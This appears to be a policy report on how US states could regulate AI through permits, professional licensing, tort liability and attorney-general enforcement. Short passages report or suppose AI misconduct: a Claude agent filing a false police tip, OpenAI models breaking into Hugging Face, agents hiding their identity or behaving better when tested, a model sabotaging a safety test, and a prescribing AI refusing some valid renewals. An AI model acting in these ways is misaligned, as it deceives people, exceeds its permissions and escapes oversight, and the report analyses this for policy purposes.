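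These results are good evidence that Waymo's cars drive safely, but much weaker evidence that California's licence makes them safer, because a large share of the miles were in Phoenix, under Arizona's looser rules. The Assembly's figures can't isolate the licence's effect either. Companies have reported 1,352 crashes in California since 2021, 435 in Arizona and 237 in Texas, but without comparable mileage for each state, these numbers mostly reflect where the cars are. Nationwide, the reports include 218 crashes with injuries, seven of them serious, and two deaths. The case for the licence rests more on the DMV's removal of Cruise, which was hiding information, than on any measured fall in crashes.

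For years the public compared companies using disengagement reports, which counted how often a test car's software handed back control or its driver took over. The count was a poor measure of safety because companies tested in different conditions, from empty suburban roads to downtown San Francisco, and each decided which takeovers to count. It could also reward test drivers for waiting too long to take over. In a 2020 post called *The Disengagement Myth*, Kyle Vogt, who ran Cruise until the dragging scandal, argued that the reports did not show whether a car was ready for commercial use. He was right, though he had an obvious interest in saying so.

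California dropped the reports in April 2026. Companies with testing permits report hard braking instead, defined as slowing by at least 3 metres per second at a deceleration above 5 metres per second squared for at least half a second, on roads with speed limits of 35 miles per hour or more. Hard braking is easier to compare between companies, though a car sometimes should brake hard.

### A licence for agents that act online

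A robotaxi can be traced to a company through its number plate. An AI agent leaves a trace on the servers of the websites it visits, but that trace may look like any other visitor's. Hugging Face couldn't tell that its intruder was a pair of OpenAI's models. A state could require agents to identify their operators to the websites they visit, which would have helped the Philadelphia police trace the false tip. Such a rule would work for an agent that makes an honest mistake, but it would be less useful against one that conceals its identity to finish a task, and it would not help with work that never leaves the developer's computers.

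California's vehicle rules apply from the first test mile on a public road, when the company may be years from having a customer. For AI agents, the nearest equivalent to that first mile is when a developer first lets a model act on the live internet, even in a test. Requiring a permit from then on would cover some of the internal use that AI laws modelled on product regulation tend to miss, including the exercise in which Claude submitted its tip.

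It is harder to decide what an agent should have to demonstrate, because a robotaxi does one job in a defined area, while people can ask a general agent to do almost anything. A state could define the stages by the agent's powers, so that a developer would first let it read websites, then send messages that a person has approved, then act alone, and only later spend money. But AI models increasingly recognise tests and might behave more carefully during them, a problem nobody has found in robotaxis. Developers also replace their models every few months, so a permit that covered every later version, as California's largely does for car software, would soon apply to a system that nobody had examined.

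The duty to tell the regulator the truth would be the easiest part to copy. A state can punish a developer for a misleading report just as it can punish a carmaker, but detecting one is harder. The DMV found out about the dragging only through another agency. For agents used inside a developer, a state would need auditors or whistleblowers to expose misleading reports. Requiring developers to report how often staff stop their agents would repeat the mistake of the disengagement reports, since a company could improve its figures by intervening less.

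California can enforce an order to stop driving autonomous cars because the cars are in the state and the police can pull over any that remain on the road. A developer based in the state would probably obey an order to switch off an agent, but someone running stolen or open weights abroad could ignore it, and blocking Californian users would not keep agents elsewhere away from Californian websites. Speed is a problem even when the company cooperates. The DMV took 11 days to suspend Cruise after it received the full video, which was quick for a government. An agent can do a great deal in that time, partly because it can act in many places at once, which a robotaxi cannot.

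A state would be better able to license agents if it did so only for particular activities, such as prescribing medicine or giving legal advice. It already decides who may do those things, and it has some idea of what competence in them requires.

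## Professional licensing

California had to create a permit for driverless cars. Every US state already requires a licence to practise medicine, law and most kinds of therapy, but legislators wrote those rules for human practitioners.

### How licensing works

A licensing statute reserves certain tasks for licence holders, and anyone who performs them without a licence commits an offence. The tasks that a profession may perform are its scope of practice. Ontario's health professions law lists 14 "controlled acts", which include prescribing a drug and telling a patient a diagnosis. US states tend to define the practice of medicine broadly and then make exceptions for nurses, pharmacists and others. A board, usually with a majority of members from the profession, decides what training and exams applicants need. It also sets rules of conduct and can suspend people who break them.

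Licensing boards have power over doctors mainly because they can end a doctor's career by revoking a licence. An AI system has no career, so a state has to decide whom its rules should bind. It can forbid companies from letting a system do work that requires a licence, make a licensed person answer for the system's output, or authorise the system under conditions.

### Bans on AI therapy

Illinois banned AI from conducting therapy in August 2025. The Illinois General Assembly's *Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act* aims to protect people from unqualified providers, "including unregulated artificial intelligence systems". According to the synopsis of the bill, the Illinois General Assembly's *HB1806* (2025), no company may offer therapy to the public unless a licensed professional conducts it. The law firm Baker Botts explains that therapists may still use AI for scheduling,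 billing and record-keeping, but may not let it conduct therapy with clients. The penalty is up to $10,000 per violation. The law firm HeplerBroom notes that the act covers anyone who serves Illinois residents, wherever the provider is.

The Nevada Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 406* (2025) focuses more on what companies claim. A company may not state, or program its system to state, that the system is a therapist, psychiatrist or doctor, according to the law firm Orrick. It also may not offer a system programmed specifically to do what would count as professional mental health care if a person did it. Each violation can cost $15,000. A therapist who uses AI to treat a patient directly also commits unprofessional conduct, according to NASW Nevada, the state's association of social workers, and risks losing a licence worth far more than $15,000.

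Colorado, Maine, Rhode Island, Tennessee and Vermont also had bans by November 2026, according to *The 7 states that ban AI therapy chatbots* (Ruder, 2026). The early effects were mixed. The Associated Press reported in September 2025 that some apps had blocked users in states with bans. Another, Earkick, dropped the word "counselor" from its website and called its product a "chatbot for self care". If a ban depends on what a company calls its product, the company can easily comply by changing the description and leaving the product as it is.

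The Reason Foundation's *Nevada's ban on AI therapists highlights regulation based on fear* objects that such laws could deny people a safe and effective treatment. There is some evidence that the treatment is effective. In a 2025 Dartmouth trial with 210 adults, those who used Therabot, a purpose-built therapy chatbot, improved more than those on a waiting list. But the researchers monitored the conversations and could step in, so the trial supports supervised use more than it supports leaving the market unregulated.

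### False doctors and legal advice

States have their simplest case when a chatbot claims to hold a professional licence. Pennsylvania brought such a case on 1 May 2026 against Character Technologies, whose Character.AI service lets people talk to invented characters. The Pennsylvania Department of State's *Petition for Review in the Nature of a Complaint in Equity* (2026) asks a court to stop the company from practising medicine unlawfully. Under the state's Medical Practice Act, officials can win such an order without showing that anyone was injured.

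A month later, *As Pennsylvania cracks down on AI* (White, 2026) reported that characters on five other sites had each given a reporter a false Pennsylvania medical licence number when asked. The reporter had picked or described a doctor character, so the companies can argue that the user had requested fiction, but a licence number is still a factual claim that anyone can check. Companies could filter out such numbers fairly easily, and Pennsylvania would then have to prove that the rest of the conversation was the practice of medicine.

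States have argued since the 1990s over whether legal software practises law. In 1999 a federal judge in Texas held that Quicken Family Lawyer, a program that helped people write wills and leases, amounted to the unauthorised practice of law. Within months the legislature amended the statute to exempt software that carries a clear notice that it is no substitute for a lawyer's advice, and an appeals court set the ruling aside. A chatbot with the same notice might well qualify for the Texas exemption.

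In states without one, a company might claim a free speech right to give legal advice. Upsolve, a nonprofit that wanted to train non-lawyers to advise people on debt lawsuits, won an injunction against New York's rules on that ground. The Second Circuit vacated the injunction in September 2025, holding that the lower court had applied too strict a test. The ruling helps states, though the case concerned human advisers.

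### A licensed person who answers for the output

Many states let professionals use AI if one of them takes responsibility. Nevada requires therapists to independently review any AI-generated report, according to the legislation tracker BillTrack50. A 2025 Texas statute, SB 1188, requires practitioners who use AI in diagnosis to review the records it creates and to inform their patients. Fines for negligent violations start at $5,000. States can easily enforce these rules against doctors, whose licences they already control, but the rules protect patients only if doctors notice the errors.

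Doctors often miss errors in AI output. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2025), in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, gave 44 physicians in Pakistan six written cases to diagnose with suggestions from ChatGPT. All the physicians had completed 20 hours of training on AI. The researchers randomly chose half of them to receive suggestions with deliberate errors in three of the six cases. Those physicians scored 73.3% on diagnostic accuracy and the others scored 84.9%, a gap of 14 percentage points after statistical adjustment (95% confidence interval 7.3 to 20.7). If both groups did equally well on the three cases without errors, the errors lowered accuracy by about 28 points on the other three. The study was small and used no real patients, but its result is more worrying because most doctors who sign off AI output will have had less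 training than these physicians.

Rosbach, Ganz and colleagues (2025) found a smaller effect when they asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the share of tumour cells in tissue images, with and without AI advice. The advice improved the experts' estimates overall, but wrong advice led them to abandon initially correct ones at a rate of 7%.

Under a review rule, reviewers therefore catch some errors and miss others, and the state can't tell from their signatures how many they miss. The state could find out by slipping cases with known errors into the reviewers' queue and counting how many they catch. Airports test baggage screeners in a similar way.

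### Utah's AI prescriptions

Utah is trying the third option, authorising the system itself. A 2024 law lets the state's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy waive rules for a company for a limited time if the agency that enforces them agrees. The office's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) allows Doctronic, a health technology company, to use AI for a year to renew prescriptions. Patients verify their identity and photograph their pill bottle. The system checks a prescription database and asks about side effects, allergies and other medicines. It then sends the renewal to a pharmacy or refers the case to a physician.

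Doctronic's AI, which is being piloted in Utah, can renew prescriptions for 191 common drugs, including psychiatric medicines and birth control but no injectables, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*. It cannot renew controlled substances, issue new prescriptions or change doses. Each renewal costs the patient $4, according to Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now*.

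The agreement reduces human review in stages:

| Stage | Patients | What physicians review |
|---|---|---|
| One | First 250 | Every renewal, before the pharmacy receives it |
| Two | Next 1,000 | Every renewal, afterwards |
| Three | All later patients | 5–10% of renewals each month |

Fierce Healthcare describes a lighter second stage in which the company samples 10% of cases. If that is now the plan, the state has given up much of the evidence it negotiated to receive.

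In return for these conditions, Utah's licensing division agreed not to treat the system's renewals as unlicensed practice. It also agreed not to discipline a doctor merely for being the named prescriber on a renewal that relied on the AI, as long as the doctor had no direct contact with the patient. That waiver removes the threat of discipline that normally gives a doctor's signature its value. The state can still cancel the agreement at any time, and patients can sue. Doctronic says it has a malpractice policy for its AI, but Michelle Mello, a health law professor at Stanford, told Marketplace in *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI* (2026) that courts have not yet decided whether the company is responsible for mistakes as a doctor would be.

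Fierce Healthcare also reports that in the first five months, the AI recommended renewal for 72 of every 100 requests. The reviewing physicians agreed with about 65 of those recommendations and asked for more information on the rest. After a second physician reviewed them, about two still had no doctor's support. The AI declined the other 28 requests, and physicians thought it had been "overly cautious" in about nine of them.

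These figures are encouraging but weak evidence. The reviewers worked for Doctronic and were judging a recommendation the AI had already made, as Qazi's physicians were when they made mistakes. A renewal also counted as appropriate if either of two doctors approved it, which favours the AI. Even with no serious errors among 250 patients, the state could be 95% confident only that such errors occur in fewer than about 1.2% of cases (3 divided by 250). Utah's AI office has started an independent review.

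The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* recorded no reports of serious safety incidents and no robust evidence of benefit after about three months. Outside testers had found weaknesses that a determined user might exploit.

In April, 11 of the 14 members of the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) called for the pilot's suspension and complained that the board had learned of the agreement only after it was made. The state refused the next day. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) pointed out that a physician was still reviewing every renewal and that the board's role is advisory. The two sides have since set up a joint working group.

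Doctronic was still in stage one after seven months, but Utah has kept adding pilots and had four by October (Bruce, 2026, *Utah's AI physician experiment expands*). One of them, Nolla Health, may start patients on acne drugs rather than just renew old prescriptions (Bruce, 2026, *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*). The state did tighten one condition by barring Nolla's terms of service from disclaiming liability for medical harm from the AI's output (Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, 2026, *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy*).

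Utah can waive only its own rules. Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) reports that federal law doesn't technically allow AI to handle prescriptions either, but that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has signalled that it won't intervene. A future administration could take a different view.

### Licensing the system as a practitioner

Eric Bressman, a physician at the University of Pennsylvania, wants to go further than temporary waivers. In *AI Prescribing Medications In Utah* (2026), he argues that a generative model is more like a human clinician than a medical device, because it can interpret lab results, adjust doses and counsel patients. He wants models to meet common standards before clinical use and to be monitored afterwards. He criticises Utah for letting a company propose its own benchmarks and study performance after launch. A bill in Congress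 would let AI systems prescribe with a state's approval, but it had not left committee when he wrote in April.

Software updates are as much of a problem for a medical licence as for a driverless car permit. One of Doctronic's founders told Fierce Healthcare that the company could "tune the system" to approve more renewals. Utah bases its review stages on the number of patients, not the version of the model, so an updated system doesn't have to return to stage one. A state could fix this by requiring the company to repeat a set of test cases after each update, and restoring full review if the answers got worse.

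AI competence is also uneven. A medical licence covers a wide range of work because someone who passes the exams can usually be trusted with work the exams didn't cover. Bressman accepts that this inference fails for models, which may excel at exam questions and still invent facts or tell patients what they want to hear. This seems a strong reason to authorise one task at a time, as Utah does, rather than grant a general licence for an "AI doctor".

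Medical boards have few people who could judge an AI model. In Utah, the AI office did most of the vetting with medical advisers, leaving the board to object. Bressman would prefer a central authority but notes that the FDA has not yet authorised any generative model. States could license models as they license doctors, who take national exams and then apply to a state for a licence. This would require a new exam but not an act of Congress.

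Existing professionals may also use licensing to keep out competitors. North Carolina's dental board, most of whose members were practising dentists, ordered non-dentists who charged less to stop whitening teeth. In 2015 the US Supreme Court held that a board controlled by people in the trade can be liable under antitrust law unless the state actively supervises it. Doctors who object to AI prescriptions have a similar interest in limiting competition, but they may still be right about safety. Utah reduced the risk of protectionism by giving its licensing board no veto, but it would have lost little by consulting the board before launch.

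### Private use of a general assistant

Licensing works best against harm from products that companies sell for licensed tasks. It can also restrain an AI agent that does such a task. Utah's conditions, for example, specify which drugs the system may renew and when it must hand over to a person. Licensing does not apply to someone who builds a weapon with stolen model weights, or to a model that becomes misaligned inside a developer, where nobody is treating patients or advising clients.

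A state could try to license the engineers who train models, as it licenses those who design bridges. But most states exempt engineers who work on their employer's own products from licensing, and the body that writes the national engineering exams dropped its software exam in 2019 because so few people took it. A worse problem for an exam in alignment is that no developer has a reliable alignment method for candidates to learn.

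Someone who asks ChatGPT at home whether to stop taking a drug may get much the same service as a patient of an AI clinic, but under far fewer rules. The developer doesn't sell the assistant as a doctor or therapist. Illinois exempts self-help material that doesn't purport to be therapy, and Nevada's ban covers only systems programmed specifically for care, which a general model is not. Boards usually find unlicensed practice through complaints and advertisements, and a private chat produces neither unless something goes wrong. The user breaks no law by following the advice. If the model runs on the user's own computer, there may be no company to pursue. Bans on specialised therapy apps could make matters worse by sending people to general assistants that weren't designed for therapy.

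Two private lawsuits test how wide this gap is. One alleges that OpenAI's assistant broke California law by advising a man on treatment for his mental health, according to CBS News' *ChatGPT gave a man unlicensed medical advice, leading to mental health crisis*. In the other, the parents of a woman with epilepsy allege that ChatGPT in effect practised medicine without a licence by designing a schedule for reducing the medication that kept her alive, according to Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*. If a court agrees, licensing law could also apply to general assistants, at least after someone has been hurt.

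## Private lawsuits and liability rules

A person can sue a company that injured them whether or not its product needed a licence. Most such cases fall under tort law, which sets out when someone who harms another person must pay for it. In the US this is mostly state law. Judges made most of the rules case by case, and a legislature can change them by statute. Federal courts hear many tort cases, often because the parties come from different states, but the courts apply the state's tort rules. Lawsuits therefore give states some power over AI developers without a new statute or agency. Even the June 2026 draft bill in Congress would have preserved common law remedies.

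### What a claimant has to prove

| Claim | What the claimant must prove |
|---|---|
| Negligence | The company owed them a duty of care, failed to take reasonable care, and so caused their injury |
| Product liability | The company supplied a product with a defect, and the defect caused their injury |
| Abnormally dangerous activity | The activity is dangerous even when people do it carefully, and that danger caused their injury |

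Liability is strict when a company has to pay even if it took reasonable care. Product liability is often strict in principle. A product can be defective because of a mistake in making it, an unsafe design or a poor warning, and claims about AI mostly concern design. In design cases, though, courts in many states ask whether a safer design was practical, which is close to asking whether the company was careless.

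Liability for abnormally dangerous activities is more clearly strict. In *Your AI Breaks It?*, Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University, gives blasting with dynamite and keeping a pet tiger as examples, and argues that courts should treat frontier AI development the same way.

If Hugging Face sued OpenAI over the July 2026 break-in, it would have good evidence of negligence, since OpenAI had relaxed the models' restrictions and its staff let the test continue after an alert. But courts often reject negligence claims for purely financial losses, so Hugging Face might not recover the cost of investigating and repairing a database. Product liability would probably not apply, because OpenAI was using the models itself and had not supplied them to anyone. If a court classed the test as abnormally dangerous, Hugging Face wouldn't need to prove negligence, but it might still have trouble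 recovering purely financial losses.

Causation is harder to prove when a criminal misuses a model. The developer can argue that the criminal's decision caused the harm, and courts often accept this unless the crime was foreseeable. Developers' own safety tests could weaken that defence. A company that added safeguards because its model might help someone build a biological weapon would struggle to argue that such misuse was unforeseeable.

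### The Hand formula and its limits

The economic case for liability is that it makes carelessness expensive. In 1947 a federal appeals judge, Learned Hand, had to decide whether a barge owner was careless to leave a barge in New York Harbor with nobody aboard. He compared the burden of a precaution (B) with the probability of an accident (P) times the loss it would cause (L). An owner is negligent if it skips a precaution when

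B < P × L

If a $1 million precaution would remove a 1% chance of $200 million in harm, the developer should take the precaution, because it prevents an expected loss of $2 million. A developer that expects to pay for the harm will take it to save money. The state doesn't have to write a technical standard, and the developer, which knows most about its model, chooses the precaution.

Negligence law works poorly for misalignment. A claimant normally has to identify something the developer should have done, and no developer has a reliable way to align a model. The claimant could argue that the company shouldn't have trained the model at all, but courts mostly judge how a company carried out an activity, not whether it should have started. Strict liability avoids this problem because the company pays whether or not a better method existed. That gives it a reason to look for one and to consider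 the remaining risk when deciding whether to proceed.

Neither rule works well when the harm is greater than the company can pay. Suppose a developer with $50 billion in assets runs a 1 in 10,000 yearly chance of causing $1 trillion in harm. The expected loss is $100 million a year, so a precaution that removed the risk for $20 million a year would be worth taking. But the developer can lose only its $50 billion, so its expected cost is $5 million a year, and it saves $15 million a year by skipping the precaution.

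Weil's essay in Noema explains that once damages would bankrupt a company and exhaust its insurance, the company has no financial reason to care how much worse the harm gets. It would make the same choice whether the possible harm were just large enough to do that or $10 trillion. Executives have other reasons to avoid a catastrophe, including their own survival, but liability adds little to those reasons.

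### Paying for a disaster in advance

Weil's main remedy in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* is a new use of punitive damages, which courts award on top of compensation. If an AI system caused an accident that nearly became an uninsurable disaster, the court would make the developer pay for having risked that disaster, while it still had the money.

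Suppose the developer in the example also has a 1% yearly chance of a smaller accident with $10 million in damage, and the same $20 million precaution would prevent both accidents. A court could set punitive damages for the smaller accident at $10 billion. The developer's expected cost from those damages would be 1% of that, or $100 million a year, so it would buy the precaution.

The remedy works only if smaller accidents are fairly common. If the chance of one in a given year were 1 in 1,000, the award would have to be $100 billion, twice what the developer owns. A misaligned model that behaved well until it could do serious damage might cause no smaller accidents.

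US law would also stop a court from awarding anything close to $10 billion, which is 1,000 times the compensation. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the Supreme Court said that few punitive awards of ten times the compensation or more would be constitutional. At nine times, the punitive award would be $90 million. The developer's total expected cost would then be about $6 million a year, including the $5 million from the disaster itself, so the developer would skip the precaution again. A state legislature can't remove this limit because it comes from the federal Constitution. The Court also held in *Philip Morris v. Williams* (2007) that a jury may not punish a company for harm to people outside the case. Weil's award would charge for a risk to the whole public, so a developer would certainly cite that decision.

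States also limit punitive damages. In a brief supporting Tesla, Washington Legal Foundation (2026), a free-enterprise group, notes that Florida requires intentional misconduct or gross negligence comparable to criminal manslaughter. A developer that followed the industry's usual safety practices would rarely owe punitive damages under that rule. Legislatures could relax these limits, and Weil's *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk* calls for wider and more flexible punitive damages as well as strict liability.

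A lawsuit also requires that someone suffered a loss. Claude's false tip to the Philadelphia police revealed something about how agents behave, but it was marked as spam, so there was little to compensate. If an incident does reach court, the jury would have to estimate how close it came to catastrophe. A jury that put the yearly chance of catastrophe at 1 in 100,000 instead of 1 in 10,000 would award one tenth as much, and expert witnesses could honestly disagree by more than a factor of ten.

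Weil also concedes that developers might eliminate the "warning shots" without making a catastrophe much less likely. For example, a company could train its agents never to touch police websites without changing their underlying aims. He would therefore allow punitive damages only if the cheapest ways to prevent the smaller harm would also reduce the larger risk, and would base the amount on how closely the two are linked. This is the right condition, but nobody can yet measure that link for misalignment.

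Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung see tort law as a "gap-filler" until governments regulate frontier AI properly. Weil (2024) argues in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* that it should have a central role, because liability directly addresses the harm developers cause to others. The gap-filler view seems more accurate for the largest disasters, at least while the constitutional limits stand. Weil's case for strict liability is stronger, since strict liability would work for any accident whose damages the developer can afford to pay.

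The Washington Legal Foundation objects instead that unpredictable punitive damages keep safer products off the market. This objection deserves some weight for driverless cars, given Waymo's low crash rates. It is less persuasive for a frontier model that mainly endangers people who never chose to use it.

### Tesla's driver-assistance verdict

*Benavides v. Tesla* is an example of a successful claim. In April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla in Key Largo, Florida, with its Autopilot driver-assistance system on. He bent down to find his phone, and the car went through an intersection at about 62 miles per hour and hit a parked SUV. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, who was standing beside the SUV, and severely injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

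In August 2025, a federal jury found Tesla 33% responsible for a fatal accident involving Autopilot. The claimants had argued that Tesla should have limited Autopilot to suitable roads and monitored drivers better (Marquette University Law School, *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla*). Tesla's share of the compensation was about $43 million, and the jury added $200 million in punitive damages. Insurance Journal (2026) reports that this was the first federal jury verdict on a fatal Autopilot accident and that the judge upheld it in February 2026.

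Tesla's appeal is pending. The punitive award is 4.7 times Tesla's share of the compensation. Washington Legal Foundation says that Florida caps punitive damages at three times that share, or about $128 million, and that the Constitution allows no more than the share itself. The claimants want the cap based on the full $129 million in compensation, including the driver's share, which would put the award within the cap. Florida's attorney general has sided with Tesla, with support from Alabama and Georgia, according to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict*. A punitive award of 1,000 times compensation has no realistic prospect when one of 4.7 times is in doubt.

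The case shows that a lawsuit can uncover evidence that a regulator might miss. Electrek reports that the judge sanctioned Tesla after an independent researcher recovered crash data that the company had told the claimants did not exist. The case does not settle whether text from a chatbot is a product, because a car plainly is one.

The verdict also came more than six years after the crash, and Tesla could change its software many times in between. Most companies settle before a jury decides. In June 2026, Tesla settled a lawsuit over a pedestrian's death (DaSilva, 2026, *Tesla Quietly Settles Suit Over Pedestrian Killed By FSD*). It also settled one over a crash into a parked fire truck (Lambert, 2026, *Tesla settles fatal Autopilot fire truck lawsuit, avoiding jury trial*). A settlement compensates the family but sets no precedent for other claimants.

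### Is a chatbot's output a product?

The best-known ruling on this question came in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*. Megan Garcia sued the company and Google in October 2024 over the suicide of her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, who had used the Character.AI app. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida ruled that the app was a product for claims that "arise from defects in the Character A.I. app rather than ideas or expressions", according to Law360's *Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide*.

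On this reasoning the app is a product but its characters' words are not, so a failure to check a user's age could be a defect, while a character's remarks about suicide could not be one by themselves. That distinction is hard to apply to a language model, because its developer's training shapes what it writes. If a company trains a model to prolong conversations, and the model keeps a suicidal teenager talking when he needs help, the harmful words result from the design.

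According to the Free Speech Center at MTSU, the judge also said she was "not prepared" to hold that the output was speech "at this stage", but she let the company assert its users' right to receive it. The free speech group FIRE, in *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc*, calls her analysis cursory and points out that courts have rejected similar claims against other media for decades.

The ruling let Garcia's claims go forward without deciding whether the app was defective, and it doesn't bind other courts. No appeals court reviewed it before the parties agreed to settle in January 2026. The trial court then dismissed the case and gave them 90 days to finalise the agreement or reopen the case, according to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026). The defendants also settled four other cases in New York, Colorado and Texas, ABC 17 News reported.

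In August 2025, Matthew and Maria Raine filed the first prominent case of this kind, *Raine v. OpenAI*, after the suicide of their 16-year-old son, Adam. They claim that ChatGPT was a defective product and that the company was negligent. OpenAI denied responsibility and argued that Adam had broken its terms of use. At the end of 2025, the court had not decided whether ChatGPT is a product.

Many more have followed. Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, counted five private complaints and eight from state attorneys general in a single week of October 2026. That week Tech Justice Law (2026), which represents families in these cases, announced three suits in San Francisco, one over the death of a 15-year-old. A Canadian mother has also sued OpenAI in California over her daughter's suicide, according to Law360's *OpenAI Hit With Another Suit Claiming ChatGPT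 Aided Suicide*. The parents in the epilepsy case have to prove that ChatGPT's medication schedule caused their daughter's death. Because that schedule is output, their case may test the *Garcia* distinction more directly than a claim about a missing age check would.

Four people are suing xAI over sexualised pictures of them that they say its chatbot Grok generated without their consent. xAI wants to move the case from California to Texas, according to KQED's *Elon Musk’s AI Company Asks San José to Halt Lawsuit*.

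### A lawsuit against development itself

On 12 November 2026, Public Citizen and three other nonprofits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco. They want a judge to stop the companies from developing or deploying new AI models, according to Swenson's *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) reports that the practices the nonprofits call unlawful include building superintelligence and letting AI systems improve themselves.

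Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) seeks an injunction rather than damages. It cites a securities filing in which Anthropic warned that insurers might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident. If that is true, compensation after the event would be no use, which helps explain why the complaint seeks a court order beforehand.

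California's Unfair Competition Law lets courts order businesses to stop unlawful, unfair or fraudulent practices. A private claimant must have lost money or property, so a nonprofit can't sue over danger to the public alone. The state's Supreme Court made this requirement easier to meet in 2023, when it held that an organisation can count staff time it diverted to respond to a threat as a loss.

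The larger obstacle is the order the plaintiffs want. No California statute forbids building superintelligence, so the judge would have to find it unfair, or unlawful under laws written for other purposes. California judges may also decline such cases when a ruling would require them to set complex economic policy, and halting an industry's research surely comes close to that. A judge could more easily define and enforce a narrower order, such as one to stop tests with access to the live internet. The case doesn't depend on whether AI output is a product. The court had not ruled by mid-November.

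### What legislatures can change

Legislators have been wary of broad liability since 2024, when California's governor vetoed SB 1047, which would have made developers liable for certain catastrophic harms. *The State of State AI Law* (Phillips-Robins and Singer, 2025) found that the main frontier bills that followed dropped this liability and focused on transparency. States have more often considered narrower changes to liability rules.

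A legislature could make developers strictly liable. Rhode Island's S 358, a 2025 bill that didn't pass, would have done this for certain injuries to people who weren't using the system. It makes sense to protect these bystanders first, because they never accepted the product's terms and can't avoid its risks. They would still have to prove what caused their injuries.

A presumption of fault or defect would help claimants who can't show exactly what went wrong inside a model, because the company would have to show that it took care or that its product wasn't defective. The European Union's new product liability directive, which applies to products sold from 9 December 2026, explicitly covers software. It allows a court to presume a defect if the company withholds relevant evidence, or if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant shows that a defect is likely.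 A state could copy the rule on withheld evidence with little burden on honest companies.

California's AB 316, in force since January 2026, prevents a company that developed, modified or used an AI system from escaping liability by arguing that the system caused the harm autonomously. In British Columbia, after Air Canada's chatbot gave a passenger wrong information about fares, the airline similarly suggested that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. A provincial tribunal rejected this in 2024 and awarded the passenger about C$800. AB 316 is useful as AI agents act more independently, but defendants can still dispute causation, foreseeability and their share of the fault.

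Legislatures can also create a right to sue without deciding whether a chatbot is a product. California's SB 243, a 2025 law on companion chatbots, lets people sue for at least $1,000 per violation that injures them.

Safe harbours reduce liability for companies that meet set conditions. A 2025 Utah law gives makers of mental health chatbots a defence against charges of unlicensed practice if they file a safety policy and follow it. An early version of California's SB 813, which stalled that year, went further by offering certified AI developers a defence against injury claims. Such a defence would give companies a strong reason to accept outside audits, but audits are limited by the tests they use, and current tests for misalignment are weak. A state could limit the protection to punitive damages, so that an audited company would still have to compensate the people it hurt.

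Tort reform can also favour companies outright. A 2026 Florida bill, SB 1616, would have limited the liability of companies that make driver-assistance systems and allowed punitive damages only in narrow circumstances. Electrek reports that the bill died in committee in March but could return.

### Which harms lead to a lawsuit

Tort law works best for physical accidents, such as self-driving car crashes. The victim knows who made the car, the damage is usually small enough for the company to pay, and product liability already applies. Chatbot users also know whom to sue, but they still have to prove that the design caused the harm and that free speech law doesn't protect the company.

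An agent's unauthorised action may lead to a claim if it causes a measurable loss and someone traces it to its source. Hugging Face would have had nobody to sue while it thought its intruder was an unknown outsider. Victims of misuse have a weaker case against the developer, because a criminal directly caused their harm. They could argue that the developer's poor security let the criminal steal the model's weights, but the damages from an attack that killed thousands could exceed what the developer was able to pay.

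Liability can counter competitive pressure to some extent, since every rival faces the same rules. Following industry practice is not a complete defence. In 1932, Judge Learned Hand held tug owners liable for not equipping their tugs with radios, though most of the industry did without them. But a start-up with few assets has less to lose than an established developer, so the threat of a lawsuit may restrain it less.

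When a model is misaligned inside the company developing it, usually nobody can sue for damages until it harms someone outside the company. For example, an employee might see a model sabotage a safety test, but no member of the public would have been injured and no customer would have bought a defective product.

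## Enforcement by attorneys general

An attorney general can sue a developer before its model has injured anyone if the developer misled the public or broke some other general law. Unlike nonprofits that sue under California's Unfair Competition Law, the state doesn't have to show that it lost money or property. This gives attorneys general some influence over developers' internal practices.

### Powers that need no AI statute

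Every state has a statute against deceptive business practices, and most also forbid unfair ones. Many state courts borrow the federal tests, under which a statement or omission is deceptive if it is likely to mislead a reasonable consumer about something that matters to their decision. The state usually doesn't have to prove that the company meant to mislead anyone. A practice is unfair if it causes substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that the practice's benefits don't outweigh. The June 2026 draft bill in Congress would have left laws of general application, such as these, in force.

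A case often begins with a subpoena or a civil investigative demand, which orders a company to hand over documents and answer questions before anyone has filed suit. The company can ask a court to narrow the demand but can't ignore it. If the attorney general finds a violation, he or she can sue for penalties, refunds and an injunction. Many companies settle, and a judge often turns the settlement into a court order, so a company that breaks it risks punishment for contempt.

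Attorneys general also send warning letters, which can reach much of an industry at once but are not legally binding. In August 2025, 44 of them wrote to 12 AI companies about chatbots that held sexual conversations with children, according to the Iowa Attorney General's *Attorney General Brenna Bird Demands Companies End Predatory AI Interactions with Kids* (2025).

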